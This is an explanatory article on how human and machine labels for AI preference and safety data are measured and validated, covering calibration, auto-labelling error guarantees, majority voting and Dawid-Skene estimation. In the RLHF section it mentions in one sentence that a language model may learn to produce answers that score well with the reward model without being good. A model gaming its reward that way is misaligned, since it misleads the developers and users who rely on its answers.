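# Quality and coverage in human and automated labelling of AI training and safety data

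## What labels are and how quality and coverage are measured

Data labelling means attaching judgements, called labels, to items of data so that an AI model can learn from them or developers can check what a model does. A label might be "unsafe" or "answer A is better". When developers first trained language models on human feedback, people had to supply the labels because no model could do so reliably. Models now do some of this work, largely because they cost less. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the 2026 price of comparing two answers at a dollar or more for a human judgement and under a cent for one from a leading AI model.

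Developers therefore have a strong reason to accept a model's output as the label without a person checking the item, which is called machine labelling or auto-labelling. But models make mistakes, and they tend to make more on harder items. Human labellers (also called annotators or raters) make mistakes too, and they disagree with one another. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have more noise and less bias than machine labels. A model labels consistently, so any bias it has recurs throughout the dataset.

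### Preference labels and safety labels

A preference label records which of two answers a labeller judged better. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on answers from many language models. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, so the user should check a recent source. The labeller preferred the longer answer, and the dataset stores the question, both answers and the choice.

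As Lambert points out, a preference label shows that labellers preferred one answer to the alternative on offer, but both may be wrong. The label often omits the strength of the preference. Some early projects had labellers mark it on an eight-point scale and then kept only their choice of answer.

Developers use preference labels in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually runs in three steps. They train a language model to follow instructions. They then fit a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score, so that its scores reproduce the labellers' choices as closely as possible. Finally they adjust the language model so that it produces answers with higher scores. The usual formula for fitting the scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

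P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r is the score. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. In the last step, the reward model replaces the labellers, and the language model may learn to produce answers that score well without being good. Developers usually add a penalty to keep the language model close to its starting point. Labellers' mistakes also reach the finished model through the scores.

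A safety label records whether or how a text breaks a safety policy. In *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026), people read difficult prompts, wrote down what they thought the user wanted, and rated each prompt on a four-point scale from "Completely Safe" to "Completely Harmful". They rated a role-play request for tips on aiming in a video game as "Completely Safe". They rated "What is an insult for someone with a hairy back?" as "Completely Harmful", though other careful readers might well dispute that rating. For training, the researchers merged the four grades into two, safe and harmful.

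Safety labels are used to train filters, which are separate models that screen what users type and what the main model answers. Developers also test filters and main models against these labels. One training set can combine human and machine judgements. *GLiGuard* (2026) took safe/unsafe labels from an existing dataset, WildGuardTrain, and used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to sort the unsafe items into 14 categories of harm. Items labelled safe were automatically labelled "benign". This saves money, but any harmful item that WildGuardTrain wrongly marks as safe is also labelled benign without being checked again.

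### Accuracy, agreement and confidence

Accuracy is the share of labels that match the gold label, which developers treat as correct when scoring other labels. Gold labels usually come from experts or from several careful raters. Accuracy can make a poor filter look good when harmful items are rare. For example, if 5% of texts are harmful, a filter that labels every text safe is 95% accurate. Researchers who build filters therefore often report F1, which combines the share of flagged items that are harmful with the share of harmful items that the filter flags.

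Agreement between labellers needs no gold label. The simplest version is the share of items on which two people gave the same label, but two people who guess will also agree quite often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means raters agree perfectly, and 0 means they agree no more often than chance would produce. In a check by Ferrao and colleagues, an expert and a second rater judged 100 model-written descriptions of what a user wanted. They agreed on whether to reject 80 of them. Chance would have produced about 50 agreements, so kappa was roughly 0.6. High agreement does not prove that labels are right, since two raters may misread a policy in the same way.

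Coverage is the share of the data that a method labels. For a pool of N items of which the model labels Nₐ, *Promises and Pitfalls of Threshold-based Auto-labeling* (Vishwakarma, Lin and colleagues, 2023) defines coverage as Nₐ/N and the auto-labelling error as the number of wrong machine labels divided by Nₐ. The error therefore excludes items that the model does not label.

Developers use a confidence score to decide which machine labels to keep. The score is a number that a model gives for how likely its label is to be right, and it is often the probability that the model assigns to that label. Developers set a threshold, keep the labels that score above it, and send the other items to people or to a stronger model. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) ran a fact-checking model 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs. Their confidence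 score was the share of the remaining runs that gave the most common verdict.

Calibration is how closely confidence scores match actual accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 90% of the labels with a score of 0.9 are correct. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026), which covers 18 text-labelling tasks, reports very poor calibration on one about empathy. The model had a confidence of at least 0.9 on 78% of the items, but only 38.3% of those labels were correct.

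Choosing which items to keep depends on scores that rank right labels above wrong ones, which good calibration does not guarantee. A model that is right 88% of the time could give every item a score of 0.88 and be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would be useless for finding the errors. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) makes this point about malware detectors. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, found that the common fix for poor calibration, which rescales all the scores by one rule, rarely changes their ranking and so does little to separate right labels from wrong ones.

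### Three curves that look alike

Researchers draw at least three different graphs of accuracy against labelling effort, and a result from one can look like a result from another.

The accuracy–coverage curve describes only the machine-labelled share of the items. To draw it, one sorts the items from most to least confident and measures accuracy on the top tenth, then the top fifth, and so on until the model has labelled everything. A useful curve starts high and slopes down to the model's overall accuracy. Rabanser and Papernot compare it with the ideal curve for a model that has the same overall accuracy, *a*, and ranks every right label above every wrong one. The ideal curve stays at 100% until coverage reaches *a*, after which accuracy equals *a* divided by coverage.

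The whole-dataset curve shows the accuracy of the finished dataset, after people have labelled the items the model passed to them. It depends on how well people label those items, which tend to be the hard ones. In Jain and colleagues' study, dividing the work improved accuracy because the raters did better than the model on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest (71.3% against 60.5%). The raters did worse than the model on the dataset as a whole.

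The learning curve has the number of human labels bought for training on its horizontal axis, and it tracks how well the trained model does on new items. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, drew such curves for probes, small classifiers that detect unsafe content from the internal activity of a larger model. They trained probes on 32 to a million labels. Their measure of error is the chance that a probe ranks a random pair of one harmful and one harmless example the wrong way round, so guessing gives 0.5. As labels accumulate, the error falls from 0.5 towards a floor that depends on the size of the monitored model:

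error = floor + (0.5 − floor) × D₀ / (D + D₀)

D is the number of labels, and D₀ is the number that covers half the distance to the floor. In one family of models, D₀ was 8,200 for the smallest, with half a billion parameters, and 240 for the largest, with 72 billion. Ten times D₀ still leaves one eleventh of the distance, so each further improvement takes more labels than the last. Wu and Wei built their examples in pairs that differ only in the words that decide the label, which largely avoids labelling mistakes. Their curves therefore measure the effect of adding labels, but not the effect of wrong ones.

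The learning curve and the accuracy–coverage curve interact in practice. In the systems that Vishwakarma and colleagues analyse, people label a batch, the developer trains a model on it, the model labels the items it can label reliably enough, and people label another batch from what remains. People also label validation items so that the developer can estimate how often the machine labels are wrong. A guarantee based on that estimate requires enough validation labels. Each round moves the model along its learning curve, which can raise the accuracy–coverage curve for the next round.

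### A worked example

Suppose a model labels 1,000 items. It is right on 490 of the 500 items where it is most confident (98%), 270 of the next 300 (90%) and 120 of the last 200 (60%). Suppose also that people are right 75% of the time on any of these items.

| Items the model labels | Accuracy on those items | Whole dataset, people right 75% of the time | Whole dataset, if every human label counts as correct |
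|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 75% | 100% |
| 500 | 98% | 86.5% | 99% |
| 800 | 95% | 91% | 96% |
| All 1,000 | 88% | 88% | 88% |

The second column is the accuracy–coverage curve, which falls steadily. A perfect ranking would have kept accuracy at 100% up to 880 items. At 800 items the model is five points below that, because 40 of its 800 most confident labels are wrong.

The third column follows a different pattern. When people label the last 200 items, they get 150 right where the model got 120, and the accuracy of the whole dataset rises from 88% to 91%. If they also label the middle 300, they get 225 right where the model got 270, and the dataset's accuracy falls to 86.5%, below the 88% the model achieves alone. Someone who looked only at the accuracy–coverage curve would have expected the more cautious threshold, with its 98% accuracy, to produce the better dataset.

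Calibration matters when the developer sets the threshold by the scores alone. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.99 on the top group, 0.97 on the middle and 0.95 on the last. The ranking is the same, so the curve does not change. But a developer who accepts everything above 0.9 will machine-label all 1,000 items with 88% accuracy, well below the roughly 98% implied by the scores.

The last column assumes that human labels are correct, as research on dividing labels between people and models commonly does. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines error over the whole dataset, as the third column does, but it also takes the human label as the truth, so giving more items to people can never raise the error. This does little harm for the mathematics and coding problems on which the method was tested, since their answers are settled. On a safety or preference question, it can hide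 the loss that the third column shows.

### The gold label is a human judgement

The example assumes that somebody knows the right label for each of the 1,000 items. In practice, whatever the gold labellers chose counts as right. Suppose the question is a plain yes or no and the gold labels are wrong on 5% of items, at random. The model's best 500 labels, 98% of which are actually right, will then score 93.2%. Its worst 200 will score 59% instead of 60%. Random errors in the gold labels therefore lower the score most where the model is most accurate. If the gold labellers and the model tend to make the same mistakes, the score can be too high instead.

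Careful work can reduce mistakes, but labellers also disagree for good reasons. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, call this human label variation and distinguish it from annotation errors, such as a misread instruction or a wrong click. For example, one labeller may value a short answer and another a kind one. Xu and colleagues note that the major public preference datasets don't record this variation, because they either rely on a single annotator for each item or merge several judgements into one.

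The origin of a gold label is not always clear either. *GLiGuard* describes the labels in WildGuardTrain as human annotations. Ferrao and colleagues had annotators relabel prompts from the wider WildGuardMix collection, and the annotators gave 27.5% of them a different safe/harmful label. The researchers suggest that disguised requests had fooled "automated labelers".

One response to disagreement among annotators is to stop assigning each text a single correct label. *Bielik Guard* (2026) trains a Polish-language safety filter on the percentage of annotators who put a text in each category. It deliberately reports no agreement scores, on the ground that they assume one correct label exists. Testing the filter still required a yes or no for every text. A text counts as hateful, for example, if at least 60% of annotators called it hateful, and the filter counts as having flagged it if its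 output is at least 50%. If 55% of annotators found a text hateful and the filter's output is exactly 55%, the test records an error even though the filter predicted the annotators' judgement perfectly.

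## Mathematical guarantees when a model labels part of the data

The worked example assumed that the model's accuracy on each group of items was already known. A developer about to machine-label a dataset has to estimate it from a limited number of human labels. Several mathematical results describe what the developer can safely conclude from those labels and how many are needed. These results grew out of the older problem of deciding when a classifier should decline to answer.

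### The option to abstain

C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) solved the problem of trading off errors against rejections for a classifier that has the true probability of every possible label. As Hellman and Raviv state his rule in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (1970), the classifier picks the most probable label and rejects the item if that probability is below a threshold t. The relative costs of an error and a rejection determine t.

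Suppose a wrong label costs $10 and passing an item to a person costs $1. A machine label with a 95% chance of being right has an expected cost of 50 cents, so the machine should label the item. At 85% the expected cost is $1.50, so a person should label it. The break-even point is 90%. Raising the confidence threshold t sends more items to people and lets fewer errors through.

Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rates. If the probabilities are right, a hundred labels that each have a 97% chance of being correct will contain about three errors, and nobody has to check the labels to know this. Today's methods need validation labels because a model's confidence scores are not true probabilities.

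Developers can rarely assign a numerical cost to an error, so they may prefer to fix an error limit and label as much as possible, or to fix the coverage and minimise the error. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that both approaches lead to the same strategy as Chow's costs. The classifier accepts items in order of expected error, lowest first, up to a threshold, and accepts items exactly at the threshold with a set probability. The score used to rank the items doesn't have to be a probability, as long as it puts them in the right order.

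With stronger assumptions, a machine can label some items without error. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) assumes that one rule in a known set generates every label. The machine keeps the rules that fit all the training labels and labels an item only if those rules agree on it. Suppose texts have a whole-number toxicity score from 0 to 100, and a text is unsafe if it scores at or above an unknown cut-off. People have labelled a text at 40 as safe and one at 60 as unsafe, so the cut-off lies between 41 and 60. Every cut-off in that range makes texts at 40 or below safe and texts at 60 or above unsafe, so the machine labels those texts and abstains on texts from 41 to 59.

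If the set of candidate rules is finite, the share of items left unlabelled shrinks at least as fast as one over the number of training labels. No other strategy that guarantees zero error can label more. This bound can fail for infinite sets. El-Yaniv and Wiener construct data on which a linear classifier must leave every item unlabelled to be sure of making no mistakes, but they also prove a guarantee for data that forms a mixture of bell-shaped clusters.

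The method also requires every training label to be correct. If the true cut-off is 50 and someone mislabels a text at 55 as safe, only the cut-offs from 56 to 60 remain possible. The machine will then wrongly label texts from 50 to 55 as safe, and the proof of correctness no longer applies.

### Why the curve depends on ranking

According to *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026), performance under a threshold reduces to how well the score ranks inputs by likely correctness. If the scores in the worked example were random, the model's accuracy would be about 88% at every level of coverage, so raising the threshold would not improve it.

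Rabanser and Papernot break the gap between a real curve and the ideal one into parts. Some items are ambiguous, so no model can label them reliably. The model may be too simple for the task. It may also rank items badly, which they measure by comparing its accuracy on the items it accepts with its accuracy on an equal number of items that it is truly most likely to get right. Chance variation in a small test set and changes in the data between training and use also add to the gap. Each part needs a different remedy. Repeated human labels help with ambiguous items, and a larger model helps if the current one is too simple.

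Rescaling the scores while keeping their order can't change the curve, because the model still accepts the same items at each level of coverage. Rounding scores into a few bins is worse, because it creates ties that must be broken arbitrarily. A better curve requires new information about individual items, for example from averaging several separately trained models.

### Labelling in rounds above a threshold

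Geifman and El-Yaniv, in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), take one finished classifier and look for a way of selecting items that keeps the error on them below a target with high probability. In a labelling project the developer wants a dataset rather than a model, and can keep training as labels come in. Vishwakarma and colleagues analyse a procedure of this kind, based on commercial services:

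1. People label a random batch of training items and a separate random set of validation items.
2. The developer trains a model on the training items.
3. For each possible threshold, the developer measures the model's error on the validation items that score above it, and drops thresholds that too few items clear for a reliable estimate.
4. The developer adds a safety margin to each estimate, in proportion to a standard deviation, and picks the lowest threshold at which the total stays within the error limit.
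5. The model labels every item above that threshold. Those items leave the pool, and the validation items above the threshold are dropped too, so that the remaining validation items still resemble the remaining pool.
6. People label another training batch, drawn from items on which the model is unsure, and the cycle repeats until the pool is empty.

The machine labels never go into the training data, which keeps one round's mistakes from teaching the next round's model.

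The safety margin matters because validation errors vary by chance. Suppose the model mislabels 8 of the 400 validation items that score above a threshold. The estimated error is 2%, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. Adding a margin of two standard deviations raises the estimate to 3.4%, so the threshold meets an error limit of 5% but not one of 3%.

Labelling in rounds can do much more than a single pass. Vishwakarma and colleagues show this with points on two concentric circles, one for each class, and a model that can only separate classes with a straight line. A line through the common centre splits both circles in half, so it is right only half the time. But far enough to one side of a line, beyond the inner circle, every point belongs to the outer circle. The model can label that slice correctly, which removes it from the pool. A new line, trained on the remaining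 points, can then cut off another slice of the outer circle. After enough rounds, mostly inner points remain, and they are easy to label.

With an error limit of 1%, the procedure labelled nearly all the points and got fewer than 1% wrong. Training a single line and then applying a threshold covered only about 25% of the points. The example is favourable, since the labels contain no noise and distance from the line reliably identifies the safe slices. It still shows that a model's average accuracy does not limit how much of the data a series of such models can label.

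### Why validation needs so many labels

Vishwakarma and colleagues prove an upper limit that holds with high probability on the error among all the machine-labelled items. The limit is the average of the validation errors from each round, weighted by how many items the model labelled in that round, plus allowances for the limited numbers of validation items and machine-labelled items.

The validation allowance is larger for more flexible models, because a developer who can choose among many combinations of model and threshold is more likely to find one that looks good on the validation items by luck. The allowance also grows when a round labels only a small part of the remaining pool, because fewer validation labels fall above the threshold. If the threshold accepts 10% of the items, it leaves only about 100 of 1,000 random validation labels to check them against.

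The allowance shrinks with the square root of the number of validation labels, so halving it takes four times as many. The number of validation labels needed in each round to keep the excess error within ε therefore grows roughly as 1/ε². For example, if the true error is near 5%, measuring it to within one percentage point, at two standard deviations, takes about 1,900 validation labels above the threshold. Measuring it to within half a point takes about 7,600.

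Vishwakarma and colleagues also prove that this growth is nearly unavoidable for methods that set a threshold from validation labels. The number of labels needed also grows as 1/ε², and if the developer collects fewer, there is at least a one-in-four chance that the true error exceeds the measured error by more than ε.

Their lower limit also contains the variance of the errors, which is small when errors are rare, so some checks need fewer labels than the square alone would imply. If a random sample of 300 labels above a threshold chosen in advance contains no mistakes, the developer can be about 95% confident that the error rate above that threshold is below 1%.

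The upper limit is much too loose to apply directly. The researchers give a specific formula for their simulated test with linear models in 30 dimensions. With 4,000 validation labels, a single round and a 95% guarantee, its validation allowance is about 170% even if the model labels everything. An error rate can't exceed 100%, so the formula gives no protection at that size. Reducing the allowance to 5% would take over ten million validation labels. The researchers say the limit is conservative because it has to cover every model that training might produce. In their simulations, the worst error shrank at about the predicted rate but stayed far below the limit. The theorem is useful for showing how the need for labels grows, but in practice the protection comes from the safety margin, whose size the developer chooses.

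### A limit on errors in the whole dataset

*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) avoids judging every possible model by starting with a fixed dataset, a finished model and a score for each machine label. The developer sets an error limit ε and a failure probability α. The procedure returns a fully labelled dataset in which, with probability at least 1 − α, at most a fraction ε of the labels differ from those an expert would give. The only randomness is in which items the experts check, so the result needs no assumption about where the data came from.

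To follow the procedure, imagine the n items sorted from most to least confident. For any cut-off u in this order, let

L(u) = (machine mistakes up to and including u) / n

The divisor is the size of the whole dataset, because experts label everything the machine doesn't. L never falls as u moves towards less confident items. The ideal cut-off, u*, is the first item at which L exceeds ε. If experts label that item and everything after it, the dataset stays within the limit.

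Finding u* would take expert labels for every item, so the developer has experts label a random sample. For each possible cut-off u, the developer uses the sample to calculate an upper bound on L(u) that falls below the true value with probability at most α. The working cut-off, û, is the first item at which this bound exceeds ε. Experts label every item from û onwards, and earlier items keep their machine labels unless the developer replaces them with expert labels from the sample.

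The proof needs only two steps:

- Any cut-off at or before u* is safe, because L never falls as the cut-off moves later. The dataset can therefore break the limit only if û comes after u*.
- If û comes after u*, the procedure has passed u* without stopping, so the bound there was at most ε. But the true value L(u*) is greater than ε. The bound at u* must then have been too low, which happens with probability at most α.

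This is why the bounds only need to hold individually. With 1,000 cut-offs and a 5% chance of failure at each, some bounds will probably be wrong, and a statistician would normally widen them all to allow for this. Here, a bound that is too low at an earlier cut-off does no harm by itself, because the procedure still has to get past u*. Only the bound at u* matters, and u* is a fixed point in a fixed dataset, even though nobody knows where it is.

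In the worked example, a 5% error limit allows 50 of the 1,000 labels to be wrong. The model makes 40 mistakes on the 800 items it is most confident about, then errs on 40% of the rest. If those later errors are evenly spread, it makes its fiftieth mistake at about item 825, so experts would have to label only the last 175.

Suppose the developer draws 200 items at random for experts to check, and calculates 95% bounds with the usual normal approximation. In a typical sample the bound reaches 5% at about item 700, so experts label the last 300 items and the sampled items before them, about 430 in all. In a pool of 100,000 items with the same pattern of errors, 2,000 draws would move the cut-off from 70% to about 81% of the pool, and the sample would be a small part of what experts label. The method therefore suits large datasets better.

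The guarantee holds however bad the model's confidence scores are, but the amount of expert labelling saved depends on how good they are. Candès and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the model is confident but always wrong on one group of items, and unsure but always right on the rest. Unless the error limit is very loose or the unsure group is very small, experts end up labelling all of the unsure items, even though the model had labelled them correctly.

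To fix this, they correct the scores separately for each group, using a small expert-labelled sample. Unlike a single rescaling rule, this can move items in one group past items in another, so it can improve the ranking. They also train a router that chooses between several models for each item, aiming to reduce the number of expert labels rather than maximise accuracy. A model that is always right but always reports high uncertainty would be useless for this, because all its items would go to the experts.

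### A limit on errors among the accepted labels

A 5% limit on the whole dataset allows 50 errors in 1,000 items, wherever they fall. If the machine labelled only 250 items, all 50 could be among them, and 20% of the machine labels would be wrong. This can happen without any strange data. A model that is right 80% of the time and whose scores carry no information makes its fiftieth mistake at around item 250. In general, if the expert labels are right,

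error in the whole dataset = coverage × error among machine labels

The whole-dataset limit may be enough for somebody who trains on the full dataset and cares about its average quality. It is a poor guide if the machine labels are concentrated in one language or category of harm, or if somebody later uses them on their own.

*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) presents conformal labelling, a method that limits the share of wrong labels among those the developer accepts. The developer starts with a small random set of human-labelled items, called the calibration set, and picks out those the model labelled wrongly. Each new machine label then gets a p-value, which is roughly the share of these known mistakes on which the model was more confident than it is on the new item. A small p-value means that the model is more confident than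 it was on nearly all of them.

The developer then has to decide how large a p-value to accept. Suppose the model labels m items and is wrong on a share π₀ of them. Accepting every label with a p-value up to t lets through about m × π₀ × t mistakes. If this accepts j labels, the expected share of mistakes is m × π₀ × t / j. Keeping that share at or below a limit α requires

t ≤ α × j / (m × π₀)

The method estimates π₀ from the calibration set and accepts the largest number of labels that satisfies this condition. It modifies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard tool for running many statistical tests at once that in effect sets π₀ to 1.

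In the worked example, π₀ is 12%, so there are 120 mistakes. At 800 items the condition gives t = 0.05 × 800 / 120, or one third, which matches the share of all mistakes that are among the top 800 (40 of 120). With perfect estimates the method would accept 800 labels, 5% of them wrong, and leave 200 items for people. The whole-dataset limit allows about 825 labels, of which 6% would be wrong. Without the correction for π₀, the procedure would hold the error to 12% of 5%, or 0.6%, and would accept almost nothing, because 2% of even the top 500 labels are wrong. Conformal labelling would also accept almost nothing from the model with 80% accuracy and uninformative scores, because selecting labels by score would not raise their accuracy above 80%.

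Huang and colleagues prove that the expected share of wrong labels among those accepted is at most α for any size of calibration set. This limit holds on average over many runs, so a particular dataset can exceed it. Their definition also counts a run that accepts no labels as having no errors. A method that accepts nothing in half its runs, and a set with 10% errors in the other half, would therefore meet a 5% limit. Developers who build a single dataset may prefer a bound on the probability that it exceeds the limit.

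The proof also assumes that the calibration items and the new ones are drawn independently from the same source. Sampling both at random from one pool meets this assumption, but last year's calibration set may not come from the same source as this year's prompts.

| Method | What the limit covers | How the limit holds | Where the data may come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds with a threshold (Vishwakarma and colleagues) | Machine labels | With high probability, plus an allowance that can be very large | Random validation items from the same pool |
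| Sampling to find a cut-off (Candès and colleagues) | The whole dataset | With a probability the developer chooses | Any fixed dataset |
| Conformal labelling (Huang and colleagues) | Accepted machine labels | On average over repetitions | Calibration and new items from one source |

### When the experts are wrong

All three methods treat the human label as correct. Vishwakarma and colleagues assume a "noiseless oracle". Candès and colleagues count a label as an error if it differs from the expert's. Huang and colleagues point out that this approach relies on "error-free expert labels", but their own calibration set needs correct labels too. For preference tasks, they define a correct output as one that matches human preferences.

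Suppose the guarantee limits disagreement with experts to a share ε of the labels, and experts would mislabel a share h of all the items. A label in the finished dataset can be wrong only if it differs from the expert's label or the expert's label is wrong, so the true error can reach ε + h. With a 5% limit and experts who err on 10% of items, up to 15% of the labels may be wrong.

For yes/no labels, the dataset can also be more accurate than the experts' labels, because a machine label that differs from a wrong expert label is right. If the dataset differs from the experts on exactly 5% of items and the experts are wrong on 10%, its true error rate is between 5% and 15%, and about 14% if the disagreements are unrelated to the experts' mistakes. The guarantee can't narrow this range because it covers only disagreements with the experts.

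If the limit applies only to accepted labels, h has to be the experts' error rate on the accepted items, which may differ from their overall rate. If experts would err on 100 of 1,000 items and the machine labels 250, all 100 could be among those 250, making the experts' error rate 40% there but 10% overall. This is unlikely if the model is confident mainly on items that people also find easy, but none of the proofs rules it out.

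Collecting more validation labels doesn't reduce h, the experts' own error rate. Tightening ε from 5% to 1% can take 25 times as many labels under the square rule, but if experts err on 10% of items, it lowers the highest possible error only from 15% to 11%.

Expert mistakes also change which items the machine labels. In the worked example, random mistakes in 5% of the gold labels cut the measured accuracy of the model's best 500 labels from 98% to 93.2%. A method that limits machine labels to a 5% error rate would reject the group and pass it to the experts, who make more mistakes on it than the model does.

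Mistakes that the experts share with the model raise its measured accuracy instead, so the method can accept those wrong labels.

On questions where careful people disagree for good reasons, h has no single value. A 5% limit then means that at least 95% of the dataset's labels match the judgment of the particular experts who did the labelling. A different group of experts could disagree with the dataset much more often.

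## How many human labels each item needs, in theory

Collecting more validation labels does not correct the experts' own mistakes. Having several people label the same item can remove some of these mistakes, but the same number of labels then covers fewer items. With a budget of B labels, a developer can have people label B items once, or B/k items k times each and keep the most common answer. For example, 12,000 labels cover 12,000 items once, 4,000 items three times or 2,400 items five times.

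### What a majority vote gains

Suppose each labeller is right on 75% of yes/no items, and one labeller's mistake makes another's no more likely. A vote of three is right if all three labellers are right or if exactly one of them errs:

0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.844

The factor of 3 counts the ways to choose the labeller who errs. A vote of five can absorb two errors:

0.75⁵ + 5 × 0.75⁴ × 0.25 + 10 × 0.75³ × 0.25² = 0.896

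Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, give the general formula for 2N + 1 labellers who are each right with probability p, where i is the number of wrong labels:

accuracy = Σ (from i = 0 to N) C(2N + 1, i) × p^(2N+1−i) × (1 − p)^i

| Labels per item | Items covered by 12,000 labels | Accuracy | Wrong labels in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 | 75% | 3,000 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 84.4% | 625 |
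| 5 | 2,400 | 89.6% | 248 |
| 7 | 1,714 | 92.9% | 121 |

Each further pair of labels adds less accuracy than the pair before, and the gain also depends on how accurate the labellers are. If three people are each right 90% of the time, their majority vote is right 97.2% of the time, which leaves little for a fourth and fifth person to add. If each is right only 60% of the time, it takes eleven people to reach 75%. If each is right less than half the time, voting makes the labels worse.

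Voting can also be less accurate than a single good labeller. If three people are right 60%, 75% and 90% of the time, their majority vote is right 85.5% of the time, so the developer would do better to use the best one alone, provided it can tell who that is.

### Shared errors and hard items

Condorcet proved in 1785 that a majority vote approaches 100% accuracy as more independent voters join, provided each is right more than half the time. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains why real groups fall short of this. People who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes, because they see the same evidence and share the same habits of thought. Labellers also work from the same instructions, which can lead to further shared mistakes.

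Suppose an ambiguous line in the instructions makes all the labellers give the same answer on 30% of items, and that answer is right 75% of the time. Voting helps only on the other 70%. Accuracy is then 81.6% instead of 84.4% with three labels, and 85.3% instead of 89.6% with five, and it cannot exceed 92.5% with any number of labels. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a rule of thumb: if the correlation between voters is γ, the vote share of n voters is about as steady as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)γ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, the vote share of a thousand voters is about as steady as that of ten independent ones.

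Hard items cause a different problem, because when most labellers misread an item, extra labels mostly make the wrong answer look better supported. Suppose labellers are right 85% of the time on four fifths of the items and 35% of the time on the rest, perhaps because those texts contain slang that most people misread. Average accuracy is still 75%. But a majority vote of three labels is now right 80.8% of the time and a vote of five 82.6%, and accuracy falls back towards 80% with very large panels, because their majority is wrong on nearly all the misleading items.

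### Estimating error rates without gold labels

Counting every vote equally wastes information when some labellers are better than others. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed, using patient records as an example, how to estimate each person's error rates when nobody knows the true answers.

The information comes from how often people agree. Take three labellers who are right 90%, 75% and 60% of the time, whichever answer is true. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, so for the first two

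2 × (agreement) − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

The developer knows only the agreement rates, which are 70% for the first and second labellers, 58% for the first and third, and 55% for the second and third. These make three equations with three unknowns. Solving them gives (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.40 × 0.16 / 0.10 = 0.64, so p₁ is 0.9 or 0.1. The solution with p₁ = 0.1, in which all three labellers are usually wrong, fits the agreement rates equally well, so the developer has to assume that labellers mostly beat chance to rule it out.

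Dawid and Skene's method also allows for more labellers, more classes, and people who make one kind of mistake more than another. For safety labels, it works like this:

1. Use the votes as a first guess at the truth. If two of three people call a text unsafe, treat it as two-thirds unsafe.
2. From these guesses, estimate the share of texts that are unsafe. Estimate also how often each labeller flags unsafe texts and how often they flag safe ones.
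3. For each text, multiply the share of unsafe texts by the probability that each labeller would have given the label they gave if the text were unsafe. Do the same for "safe", and divide each product by the sum of the two.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Suppose 20% of texts are unsafe. A careful labeller flags 90% of unsafe texts and 5% of safe ones, while two careless labellers each flag 60% of unsafe texts and 30% of safe ones. The careful labeller flags a text and the careless ones pass it. Multiplying the share of texts in each class by the probability of each labeller's vote gives 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0288 for "unsafe" and 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0196 for "safe". The text is therefore about 60% likely to be unsafe, although the majority vote is "safe".

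The benefit depends heavily on the kinds of errors labellers make. In simulations for *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), the method beat majority voting by 3.0 to 3.5 percentage points when no labeller was worse than chance. It won by 8.7 to 10.8 points when two of twelve labellers were hostile and all were more likely to miss a true case than to raise a false alarm. In *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025) derive limits on labelling noise within which a plain majority vote is the best rule.

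The method fails when too few people label the same items. With one label per item, its first estimate of the correct answer is whatever the labeller chose, so every labeller appears perfect. With two labellers, it can't determine both of their accuracies from a single agreement rate.

It also fails when labellers share mistakes, and can then give wrong answers with high confidence. Suppose the careful labeller is right 90% of the time and the two others, each right 60% of the time, always copy one another. They agree with the careful labeller on 58% of items and with each other on all of them. The equations above then give an accuracy of 100% for the copiers and 58% for the careful labeller. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) works through a case with AI judges where assuming independence leads to the wrong label even when each judge's true error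 rates are known.

### Labelling again or labelling more

The calculations so far measure the quality of the labels, but developers often want labels in order to train a model. Training can average out random mistakes across similar items, much as a vote averages out mistakes among the labels for one item, so better labels don't always produce a better model.

Sheng and colleagues tested this on 12 public datasets by flipping correct labels at a chosen rate and training decision trees on the resulting data. On a mushroom dataset with 100 items already labelled at 60% accuracy, relabelling those items improved the model more than labelling new ones. With 50 items labelled at 80% accuracy, labelling new items helped more. Once the learning curve has flattened, extra items add little, but cleaner labels can still improve the model.

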